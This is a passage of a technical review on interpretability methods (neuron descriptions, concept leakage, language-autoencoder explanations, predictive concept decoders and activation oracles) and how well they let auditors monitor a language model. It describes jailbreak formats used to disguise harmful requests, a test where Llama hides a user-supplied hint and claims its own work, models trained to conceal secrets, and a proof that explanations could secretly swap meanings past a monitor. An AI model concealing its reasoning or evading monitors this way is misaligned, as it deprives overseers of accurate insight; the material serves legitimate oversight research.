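Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. A low description score is still a good reason to distrust a label, and scores can be used to compare how easy two dictionaries are to describe if both go through the same pipeline. Finding out whether the subject model uses a concept requires changing the concept inside the model and observing what happens.

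### Describing the model's own neurons

Some researchers now argue that interpretability doesn't need a learned dictionary because the model's own neurons are good enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation. Neurons are therefore certainly part of the model's computation, whereas it is uncertain whether a learned concept is.

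*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE concepts. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann worked on both this paper and the PCD. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its value can be positive or negative.) Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one job.

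The companion paper has more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

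- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's strong activity token by token, and these predictions replaced the real values inside the model. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write new text, and some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

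Random text makes the first test fairly easy. The second test is more informative than a correlation because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that affects the model. Tigges and colleagues also include comparisons with random directions, a kind of control that the PCD's encoder tests lack.

Neuron descriptions can have the same gap as a PCD's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its description from the pipeline of Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John, because that pipeline describes neurons by what activates them, not by what they add to the model's output. Neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts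 less when judged by output. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The same change of perspective might help with a PCD, where nobody has described the columns of W_emb that the decoder receives. The column for the "Jeff" concept may well give the decoder information like "male", and one could check by adding that column to the decoder's input and seeing how its answers change.

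Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

But a model needs far more neurons than anyone could read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure of 92.2% also leaves out an expert that processes every token in the Qwen model. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8%.

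The comparison somewhat disadvantages neurons, since the whole model depends on them, while a PCD's concepts only have to help a decoder answer questions. But a PCD passes on just 16 concepts per token, and an auditor who started from neurons would still need a way to choose the few that matter for a particular question.

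## What the concept list can carry beyond its descriptions

An auditor of a PCD's answer reads descriptions of the active concepts, while the decoder works from the concepts' identities, strengths and combinations. A concept's strength, or a pattern of several concepts, can therefore give the decoder information that no name or description mentions. Researchers call this leakage. For example, suppose the concept described as "jeans" or "denim" tends to score about 2 when the user is a woman and about 3 when the user is a man. An auditor who looks it up learns that the text relates to trousers, but the decoder can also infer the user's gender.

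### How much the list can hold

Counting the possible lists gives an upper limit on how much information can pass. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry

log₂ (number of ways to choose 16 from 32,768) ≈ 196 bits

per token. Over the 16 middle tokens of a pretraining passage, that comes to about 3,100 bits. The strengths add more. Rounding each one to 256 levels, for instance, would still leave 8 bits per concept, or 128 bits per token.

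The choice of concepts alone can carry nearly six times as much information as the passage could contain. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17 bits. The activations at the middle tokens depend on 16 prefix tokens and 16 middle tokens, which together carry at most about 543 bits. Real text carries much less because many words are predictable.

This is a rough calculation from the settings that Huang and colleagues published, not a measurement or a figure from their paper. A linear encoder may fall far short of the limit, because concepts with similar directions tend to be active together and most combinations never occur. But the margin is wide, since an encoder that only ever used 1,000 of its concepts could still carry about 1,800 bits by choosing 16 of them at each of 16 tokens.

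Top-k selection gives a person a short list to read, but that list can still carry a lot of information to the decoder. Sixteen entries per token do not by themselves force the encoder to discard anything about the passage. What the encoder discards depends on how simple it is and on the training objective. The answer to a typical question also requires very little information. For example, recording whether the model assumes that a user is male, female, non-binary or none of these takes at most two bits.

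### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Leakage is easier to study in CBMs, because each concept's value can be compared with a human label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the problem to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a CBM's concept estimates and found that accurate estimates can depend on parts that don't show the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when a CBM passes on its concepts as continuous values, such as probabilities, the final predictor can use information in those values about other concepts or about the answer itself.

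A concept can be perfectly accurate and still leak. In a made-up example, a CBM has to tell two bird species apart, and half the birds of each species have black wings.

| Bird | Estimated probability of black wings |
|---|---|
| Species A, black wings | 0.97 |
| Species B, black wings | 0.92 |
| Species A, other wings | 0.08 |
| Species B, other wings | 0.03 |

The estimate is right for every bird when rounded to "yes" or "no". Knowing whether a bird has black wings doesn't help tell the species apart, but each of the four values identifies the species. A person who reads "black wings: yes" couldn't tell how the model reached its answer.

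Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B on average. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it to define two forms of leakage:

- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the value the model passes on for it, Cⱼ is the true label of another concept, and Y is the correct final answer. In the bird example, Ĉᵢ provides one bit of information about the species and Cᵢ provides none, so the task leakage is one bit.

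Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a score for each form of leakage. They report that the two scores strongly predict what happens when someone corrects a model's concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. They also applied the scores to concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. These models are designed to let task information through, but Parisini and colleagues found that information about other concepts leaked as well.

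Neither score applies directly to a PCD, whose concepts have no true labels. The simulator that scores descriptions predicts a concept's strength from its description, and these predictions could substitute for the labels. If the real strengths of the "jeans" concept revealed more about users' gender than the predicted strengths did, the difference would be a rough measure of leakage.

### Predicting a concept and encoding only that concept

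*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training of a CBM does nothing to prevent leakage. Training optimizes each value to predict its concept, which ensures that the value contains information about the concept but doesn't keep other information out. If the model represents each concept with a long enough vector, that vector could encode the entire image and still predict the concept perfectly.

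For a value to contain only its concept, it must satisfy

I(Z; X | C) = 0

where Z is the value, X is the input and C is the concept's true label. In words, anyone who already knows whether the concept is present learns nothing more about the input from the value. The bird example breaks this condition, because among birds with black wings, 0.97 and 0.92 still distinguish the species.

Almudévar and colleagues enforce the condition by adding a penalty to the training loss, and call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. With a yes/no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Small differences in that value between two birds with black wings then raise the loss, so training pushes the network to remove them.

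The test used MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, and the task was to name each object's shape. The training data had labels for most of the other properties, but not for the object's setting on a horizontal and a vertical axis. The leakage columns show how much more of the uncertainty about each unlabelled property the concept values removed than the true concept labels did.

| Model | Leakage, horizontal axis | Leakage, vertical axis | Accuracy on shape |
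|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The CBM leaked nearly as much information as a network with no concepts. Some of that information was useless for the task, since Almudévar and colleagues had chosen the vertical axis as a property that doesn't affect it. The fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9% suggests that the labelled concepts carry little information about an object's shape, and that most of the CBM's accuracy came from information its concepts do not describe.

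The penalty was less effective on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and lorries, even the strong version only reduced leakage from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult when the data vary a lot.

A PCD has even less protection than a CBM, because nothing in its training loss ties a concept to a meaning. The nearest equivalent of the penalty would be to give every active concept the same strength. The strengths would then carry no extra information, but the choice of concepts could still carry up to 196 bits per token.

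### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. If the concepts for an animal classifier do not include scales, a model that uses only those concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. The classifier can be accurate only if the missing information reaches the predictor some other way.

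Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which must meet two conditions. Sufficiency requires the model to keep all the information about the answer that the labelled concepts lack. Localisation requires that whatever a labelled concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when every labelled concept is set to its true value. To keep this error low, the predictor has to use corrected concepts well, and any extra information has to survive the correction.

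One test used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 labelled concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values and the new loss term identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a CBM designed to avoid leakage. The two models estimated their labelled concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as in two training runs of the non-leaky model (4.45). Without the new loss term, the overlap was 2.01.

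This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its answers. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy presumably come from the 500 unnamed values, and we can't learn much about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights by comparing the five largest.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either when its concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But when a non-leaky CBM without a concept for scales makes mistakes about reptiles, a person can see why from its concepts, whereas a leaky one gets the reptiles right for reasons that don't appear in the list. Leakage may be worth accepting for someone who wants a bird identified. It defeats much of the purpose of using a PCD to check another model, though, because the auditor can't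 tell a correct answer with an irrelevant concept list from a lucky guess.

Researchers who train SAEs want each concept to respond to only one thing, and Espinosa Zarlenga also suggests that localisation is a formal version of this goal. On this view, interpretability researchers already accept that a model's activations contain far more information than any list of names covers, and they try to find where each piece of it is. The present PCD design passes described concepts and undescribed information through the same 16 numbers. A PCD could instead keep them in separate channels, as the model with 500 extra values does, so that an auditor could at least measure how much an answer depends on the undescribed part.

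### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that the two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that corrections help. Correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

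A simple example (not the one in their proof) shows how correcting a concept can make the answer wrong. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when a certain concept is present, and the model gets the concept wrong 10% of the time. Its leaked information includes a flag that marks these mistakes, and the predictor has learned to reverse the concept whenever the flag is on, so its answers are always right. If a person corrects the concept but leaves the flag alone, the predictor reverses the corrected value, and the answer becomes wrong in exactly the cases the person corrected.

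In practice, people correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than before any correction.

Adding a second term, which penalises the model whenever one more correction increases its error, reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase by 92.6%. Accuracy without corrections was about 78% in every version. Harm was more common when the labelled concepts left out more of the relevant information, so corrections are least reliable in the models that depend most on leakage.

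These results show that a predictor can depend on how its inputs fit together, but not that partial corrections are usually disastrous, since the worst increases were already small on average before Verghese and colleagues added the second term. The same could happen when someone switches off one of a PCD's concepts to see whether the answer changes. The decoder would receive a combination that may never have occurred in training, and its answer could change for that reason alone.

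### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

Leakage also depends on how many concepts the final predictor can combine. While developing VLG-CBM, a CBM that labels its training images automatically, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) replaced the trained concept layer with a random one, whose "concepts" meant nothing, and trained a linear classifier on top. As *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, the classifier could match the underlying image network's accuracy once the number of random concepts approached or exceeded the number of features in that network.

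Suppose an image network summarises each picture in two numbers, u and v, and two random concepts compute u + v and u − v. Half the sum of the two concepts is u, and half their difference is v. A linear classifier can learn weights that do this, so it loses no information, whatever the concepts are called. Related studies found that CBMs with random words as concepts could match those with sensible ones.

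A classifier that can use only five concepts per class has too few inputs to rebuild hundreds of features. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class, and comparing CBMs only at the same NEC.

De Santis and colleagues point out that NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, even if different pictures of the same class need different ones. Their replacement, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is calculated for each decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its value multiplied by its weight, and NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least a chosen share of the total, usually 95%. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top three account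 for 96% of the total, so the NCC is 3. The reported figure is an average over pictures and classes.

A low NCC doesn't rule out leakage, and VLG-CBM is the best example. To save effort, its original version labelled each concept only on images of the classes the concept was supposed to describe. If a concept has positive labels for only one bird species, it is almost the same as a label for that species, whatever it is called. When De Santis and colleagues used random words as concepts, this version came close to the accuracy of the original image network with an NCC of about 1.5. After they labelled every concept on all the images, accuracy dropped for both real concepts and random words.

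De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from an SAE trained on the image network. GPT-4.1 names each concept and then marks whether it is present in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. Real names clearly beat random words with three to five contributing concepts, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. They conclude that limiting the number of contributing concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

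Some of this reasoning applies to a PCD. Its dictionary has eight times as many concepts as the activation has dimensions, so a decoder that received every score could recover the activation almost perfectly. Keeping only 16 scores prevents this simple kind of recovery. But NEC and k limit different things. A class with an NEC of 5 always depends on the same five concepts, whereas a PCD's encoder picks a new set of 16 at every token, and which concepts it picks is also information. For a hundred-token prompt, the decoder can combine any number of the 1,600 entries in one answer, and in far more complicated ways than a linear classifier can.

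M-CBM also suggests a more direct remedy, which is to train new detectors on labels so that the values match the concept names more closely. De Santis and colleagues do this instead of using the SAE's own values as the bottleneck, because a concept name is "only a hypothesis" about what the value tracks. Naming and labelling cost them about $0.16 per concept. At that price, the PCD's dictionary would cost roughly $5,000, although labelling tokens may be harder than labelling pictures. The decoder would then have to learn to work with the new detectors, and its answers might get worse, as they did when Huang and colleagues gave it an SAE's encoder.

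### Bottlenecks made of text

Another way to close the gap is to use ordinary language as the bottleneck, so that the person and the second network receive the same words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and, independently, Chalnev developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which do this. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short English text about it. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both first learn from explanations that another language model wrote. Further training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original.

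The words can still mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a person. Denamganaï proves that no measure of reconstruction can detect this. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, so that no two texts become the same. Suppose the verbaliser applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading. Then

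(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

and the pair rebuilds every activation exactly as before. If σ swaps "refuse" and "comply", the explanation for a model that is about to refuse would describe one that is about to comply. Reconstruction would be just as good, and a person would come to the opposite conclusion.

Denamganaï also proves that a monitor (a person or model that reads the explanations) does as well on the relabelled texts as it would on the original texts if it misunderstood the words in the same way. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on whether writer and reader agree on what the words mean, which reconstruction doesn't measure. The proofs don't show that real NLAs swap words like this. Both models start out knowing English, which makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and Denamganaï notes that among the NLAs that training produces, those that reconstruct better might still give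 more useful explanations.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites suggests that explanations can be useful for reconstructing activations even when most of their claims are false. Researchers trained two NLAs on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started one from deliberately implausible explanations. After training, that NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, almost as much as the standard NLA's 70%. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. A few accurate details, such as the last word of the text, may be enough to rebuild most of an activation. Training for reconstruction also lowered the standard NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

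### Telling true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï then measured what a monitor can learn from NLA explanations. A language model wrote short, true statements about real conversations, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two details. A second language model had to pick out the true statement, using either the conversation itself or the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score is the share of false versions that the true one beats, with ties counting as half.

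Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï also gave the monitor evidence from the wrong conversation, which sets a floor, and reported the gain:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The table gives the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, the monitor received a reworded version of the true statement, so it couldn't rely on matching phrases.

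| Evidence | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |

In a second model, Gemma-3-12B, explanations gave a gain of about 25%. Explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. The Qwen monitor scored 0.857 when the false statements were accurate descriptions of other conversations. The explanations therefore get the general subject right but lose or distort the details. Denamganaï links this to training, which never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. The verbaliser is also like a speaker who can't see which alternatives the listener is considering.

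The comparison is one-sided because every statement was about the conversation, and an explanation can't contain more information about the conversation than the conversation itself. Denamganaï therefore also tested something that can't be determined from the conversation. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Telling these cases apart required running the model without the hint.

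The activation contained some of this information. A simple linear classifier scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions using Qwen's activations, and 0.87 and 0.76 using Gemma's. Guessing would score 0.5. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at that position mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor could explain these failures, so Denamganaï tested for one. The test used the reconstructor as a monitor, converting the explanation and each candidate statement into activations and comparing them. If the verbaliser and reconstructor shared a code, that reconstructor should do better than one trained with a different NLA. Qwen's own reconstructor had no such advantage. Gemma's gained 12.2 percentage points more than the other reconstructor on the original wording, but did worse than the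 other when the true statement was reworded. Since both NLAs were poor at telling true details from false ones, private codes can't be the main reason.

### From text to a sparse list

The relabelling proof also applies to a PCD's training loss, which doesn't depend on the descriptions, so a low loss is no evidence that they are right. But a PCD also has a description score, which the proof leaves out and which tests each description separately. If someone swapped the "refuse" and "comply" descriptions, both scores would drop. The description score doesn't test weaker activity, combinations of concepts, or what the decoder has learned to do with each concept.

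A sparse list also leaves less room for fabrication. A verbaliser can write fluently about something that was never in the activation, whereas a PCD's encoder only identifies which dot products were among the 16 highest. Because the same concept recurs in thousands of texts, people can discover errors in its description over time. But the decoder writes freely, so its answers can contain made-up details, as an NLA's explanations can.

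The gains of 12% and 25% do not transfer to PCDs, because an NLA explanation covers one activation at one token, while a PCD passes on concepts from every token of a prompt. The loss of detail might transfer, since PCD training doesn't require the list to rule out similar but false accounts either. But the PCD's many word-specific concepts might help it keep details such as names.

Denamganaï's test accepts any text in place of the NLA's explanation, so it could help measure how much information a PCD's concept list carries beyond its descriptions. One monitor would read only the descriptions of the most active concepts, and another would read the decoder's answer to a general question about the conversation. If the gain from the decoder's answers were much larger than the gain from the descriptions, the decoder would probably be using information in the list that the descriptions leave out.

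## What the bottleneck gains and costs in tests

A decoder that receives only 16 concepts per token may miss things that a decoder with the full activations would detect. To measure how much it misses, Huang and colleagues tested several versions of their system on the same questions.

| Version | What the decoder receives at each token | Did it train on this kind of input? |
|---|---|---|
| PCD, k = 16 | 16 re-embedded concepts | Yes |
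| PCD, k = 32 or 64 | 32 or 64 re-embedded concepts | No |
| PCD, bottleneck removed | The full activation | No |
| LatentQA decoder | The full activation | Yes |
| Prompting | Nothing; the subject model answers for itself | – |

The LatentQA decoder and the PCD with its bottleneck removed have the same architecture and input. They trained on the same web text and questions about users, but only the PCD had a bottleneck during training.

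### What the model assumes about its user

For the questions about users, Huang and colleagues trained the decoders on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes and tested them on the other two, gender and age. The decoders received activations only from the user's message, so they had to rely on whatever information the subject model's attention had carried there from the system prompt. The questions were multiple-choice, with "none of the above" as an option.

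The PCD caught up with the LatentQA decoder at about 36 million tokens of pretraining, but did poorly when a frozen SAE encoder replaced its own.

This is an easy test for a bottleneck, though, because each answer contains little information. A bottleneck should hurt performance most when the answer depends on many details at once.

### Dangerous requests in disguise

Huang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that Llama normally refuses and put each one into three jailbreaks. One has three characters tell a story a word at a time, another hides the request among harmless writing tasks, and the third asks for the missing part of a story about a dream. For each prompt, they sampled up to ten responses, stopping once GPT-5-mini judged that Llama had complied, and they dropped the few prompts that never worked.

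The decoders received activations from the prompt but not from Llama's response. Each decoder was asked five times per prompt what the assistant was thinking about. GPT-5-mini counted an answer as showing awareness of the danger only if it named the whole harmful action. Describing the story or essay, refusing, or starting to give the instructions did not count.

Llama itself also answered such questions, either about its own conversation or as an outside observer reading a transcript. When the transcript included the forbidden response, Llama sometimes refused to discuss it. When the response was missing, Llama sometimes responded to the jailbreak instead of the question.

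On the dream jailbreak, the PCD with k = 16 named the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On the three-character story, it did far worse, and removing the bottleneck more than tripled its score. With k = 16, the PCD began to recognise this jailbreak only after about 72 million tokens of pretraining.

The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The dream prompt states the harmful action in one piece, while the three-character prompt splits it into separate words and gives one to each character. The whole action may therefore never be prominent enough at any one token to reach the top 16.

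The wording also limits what the test can show, because a decoder can name the requested action by recovering words from the prompt, without detecting what Llama is about to do. Every prompt was also a successful jailbreak, so the scores measure how often the decoder detects a dangerous subject, not whether it can distinguish a model that will comply from one that will refuse. Adding disguised requests that Llama refused would test this distinction.

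### A hint that the user asked the model to hide

In the next test, a user asks Llama for a prime number, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th. The user's message includes the answer, calls it a "top-secret shortcut", and asks Llama to pretend that it worked the number out. Huang and colleagues checked that Llama could give the right number with the shortcut but not without it. They then asked the decoders whether the assistant was using any shortcuts, ten times for each of the 50 questions.

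The PCD without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, followed closely by the LatentQA decoder. With k = 16, the PCD had some success only after the full 72 million tokens. Llama did much worse when asked directly, and one of its answers credited "some clever math and a dash of computational magic".

Llama must have used the hint, because it couldn't answer without one. But the decoder could pass the test without detecting that Llama used it. Several of the PCD's answers repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut" from the user's message, and the judge is told to accept that phrase as a sign of the hint. The right answer is also the same in all 50 cases, so a decoder that tended to answer "yes, a hint" would score well. Huang and colleagues do not report what the decoders answered when there was no hint.

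### Concepts planted in the activations

In the fourth test, the user's message is just "Hi.", so the decoder cannot recover the concept from its words. Huang and colleagues add the direction for one of the 58 concepts described earlier, such as trumpets or satellites, to Llama's activations. They ask the decoder whether the assistant is thinking about any specific concepts, and GPT-5-mini grades each answer as directly relevant, related or unrelated.

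The PCD named the planted concept much more often than the LatentQA decoder or Llama itself, although no decoder had trained on altered activations. Llama had an advantage because the researchers kept adding the concept while it wrote its answer. The PCD's score with k = 16 rose with pretraining until it matched the score without a bottleneck.

The decoder's answers vary a lot in quality. For trumpets, one answer mentions musical instruments, including "trumpets, guitars, and drums". For satellites, the answer is about space and astronomy, which counts as related. For shouting, the answer is a version of the question.

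This is the best evidence that the PCD's decoder reads something other than the prompt. It is also a test that suits top-k selection. Adding c times a vector v to the activation changes the score of concept i by exactly

c (wᵢ · v)

where wᵢ is the concept's direction. If c is large, every concept that points roughly the same way as v jumps up the ranking, and it does so at every token of the message. A concept that arises in ordinary text may be much fainter, so it is more likely to miss the cut.

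### Changing k after training

Although the decoder trained only with k = 16, raising k to 32 helped it recognise jailbreaks, but raising it to 64 sometimes made the results worse.

Two effects probably compete. A longer list lets through concepts that just missed the top 16, which gives the decoder more information. It also produces vectors unlike those from training. If all the contributions had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of k:

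√16 = 4, √32 ≈ 5.7, √64 = 8

In practice the growth is probably smaller, because concepts further down the ranking have lower scores. Still, a decoder trained only on vectors of length 4 may decode one of length 8 poorly.

A method from *Activation Oracles* could separate the two effects. It inserts an activation v by adding it to the decoder's own vector h, after rescaling it to the same length:

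h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

With this rule, the inserted vector would have the same length for every k. If k = 64 still did worse than k = 32, the vector's length could not be the reason. One could also vary k during training so that the decoder learned to handle longer lists.

An auditor can easily run a check by changing k, the number of concepts per token. If the decoder's output mentions explosives with 32 concepts per token but not with 16, one or more of the 16 added concepts probably made the difference.

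### Training with a bottleneck and then removing it

On the jailbreaks, the PCD without its bottleneck did substantially better than the LatentQA decoder. This is odd, because only the LatentQA decoder had trained on full activations.

It helps to look at how PCD training starts. Huang and colleagues give the encoder random directions of length 1, set the constants to zero, and make W_emb the transpose of W_enc. At that point the encoder's output is

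a′ = Σ (wᵢ · a) wᵢ, summed over the top 16 concepts

and its dot product with the original activation is Σ (wᵢ · a)², which can't be negative. The output therefore leans towards the activation from the start. For 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two comes to about 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of unrelated vectors. Training may strengthen or weaken this resemblance. If some of it survives, a full activation is not completely foreign to the decoder.

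That might explain why the decoder can use full activations at all, but not why it outperforms a decoder trained on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to focus on "more granular concepts". Their idea may be that a decoder with full activations can lower its loss by using broad signals, such as the topic of a passage, and so never learns to use the details. A decoder that receives only a few separate concepts has to get as much information as it can from each one.

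Other explanations fit the results about as well. Discarding most of the activation may act like noise, which often makes networks more robust when added during training. The finetuning data could also be responsible, since the LatentQA decoder learned from SynthSys to search full activations for facts about users and may have kept doing so when the question was about something else. The PCD's decoder could not have learned to do this, because it never received a full activation during finetuning.

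Some of the tests that could tell these explanations apart need little new work:

- GPT-5-mini's grades for the planted concepts already separate direct hits from related answers. If the bottleneck teaches the decoder to use finer concepts, the PCD should have a large lead in direct hits, while the LatentQA decoder should get the general area right nearly as often.
- Huang and colleagues have already trained a decoder with a frozen SAE encoder. Removing the bottleneck from that version would show whether sparse inputs are enough or the encoder has to learn too.
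- A new decoder could train on full activations with added noise. If it did as well as the PCD, the benefit would not depend on having separate concepts.

The benefit isn't universal. On the hints, the PCD's lead over the LatentQA decoder was small. On the questions about users, removing the bottleneck made the answers worse once the PCD had trained on at least 36 million tokens.

### How much weight the scores can bear

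These results all come from one subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small and dates from 2024. Larger models may represent a disguised request more clearly, or in ways that a single linear layer cannot pick out. Nobody has published PCD results for a larger model that would settle this.

The scores also depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement, except on the multiple-choice questions, and its categories can be debatable. For example, one answer from the LatentQA decoder said the assistant was using a shortcut, a pre-calculated list of primes. The judge's instructions class using a lookup table as solving the problem, so this answer would probably not count as revealing the hint.

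The jailbreak scores are also somewhat inflated. The answers depended heavily on how the question was phrased, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and reported the best one for each combination of method and jailbreak. Suppose a method's true rate is 40% with all three wordings. With 50 prompts and five answers to each, the best of the three scores would be roughly 3 to 6 percentage points too high by chance, or less if the same prompts are difficult under every wording. This inflation is too small to explain the 20-point lead on the dream jailbreak, but it might explain smaller differences. *Activation Oracles* avoids the problem in its tests on models with secrets by choosing between two wordings on a separate set of prompts.

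An auditor faces the same sensitivity without knowing the right answer, and so can't tell which wording works best.

### Decoders that read the full activations

An Activation Oracle is a LatentQA decoder trained on a wide mix of tasks. It reads the full activations together with the question, so no encoder has to filter them in advance. However, it provides no list of concepts to inspect. *Activation Oracles* acknowledges that the method gives answers "without exposing the underlying reasoning or mechanisms".

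Activation Oracles are trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about system prompts, some are yes/no questions about texts, and in the rest the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. The LatentQA decoder in the PCD experiments was trained on a narrower mix, so the PCD's lead over it doesn't show that the PCD would beat an Activation Oracle.

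The oracles' main tests use models trained to conceal information. In one, twenty versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B each give clues to a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This test is harder than the PCD's tests on jailbreaks and hints because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B follows coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles also worked on a wider range of subject models than the PCD did, including Claude Haiku 3.5.

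Inserting the activations at layer 1 of the oracle's decoder instead of layer 0 raised the score on the coded instructions by 11%. This may matter for PCDs, which use layer 0, although a PCD, unlike an oracle, has W_emb to adapt its vectors.

### Trouble on safety-relevant tasks

Other researchers have found the released oracles hard to rely on. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes two ways an oracle can look better than it is. It can recover the words near an activation and answer from those, which is called text inversion, or it can answer from its own general knowledge.

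The oracles did badly when the task ruled out text inversion. The blog version, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details:

- When the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the subject model wrote it, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, even one whose answer was −8369.
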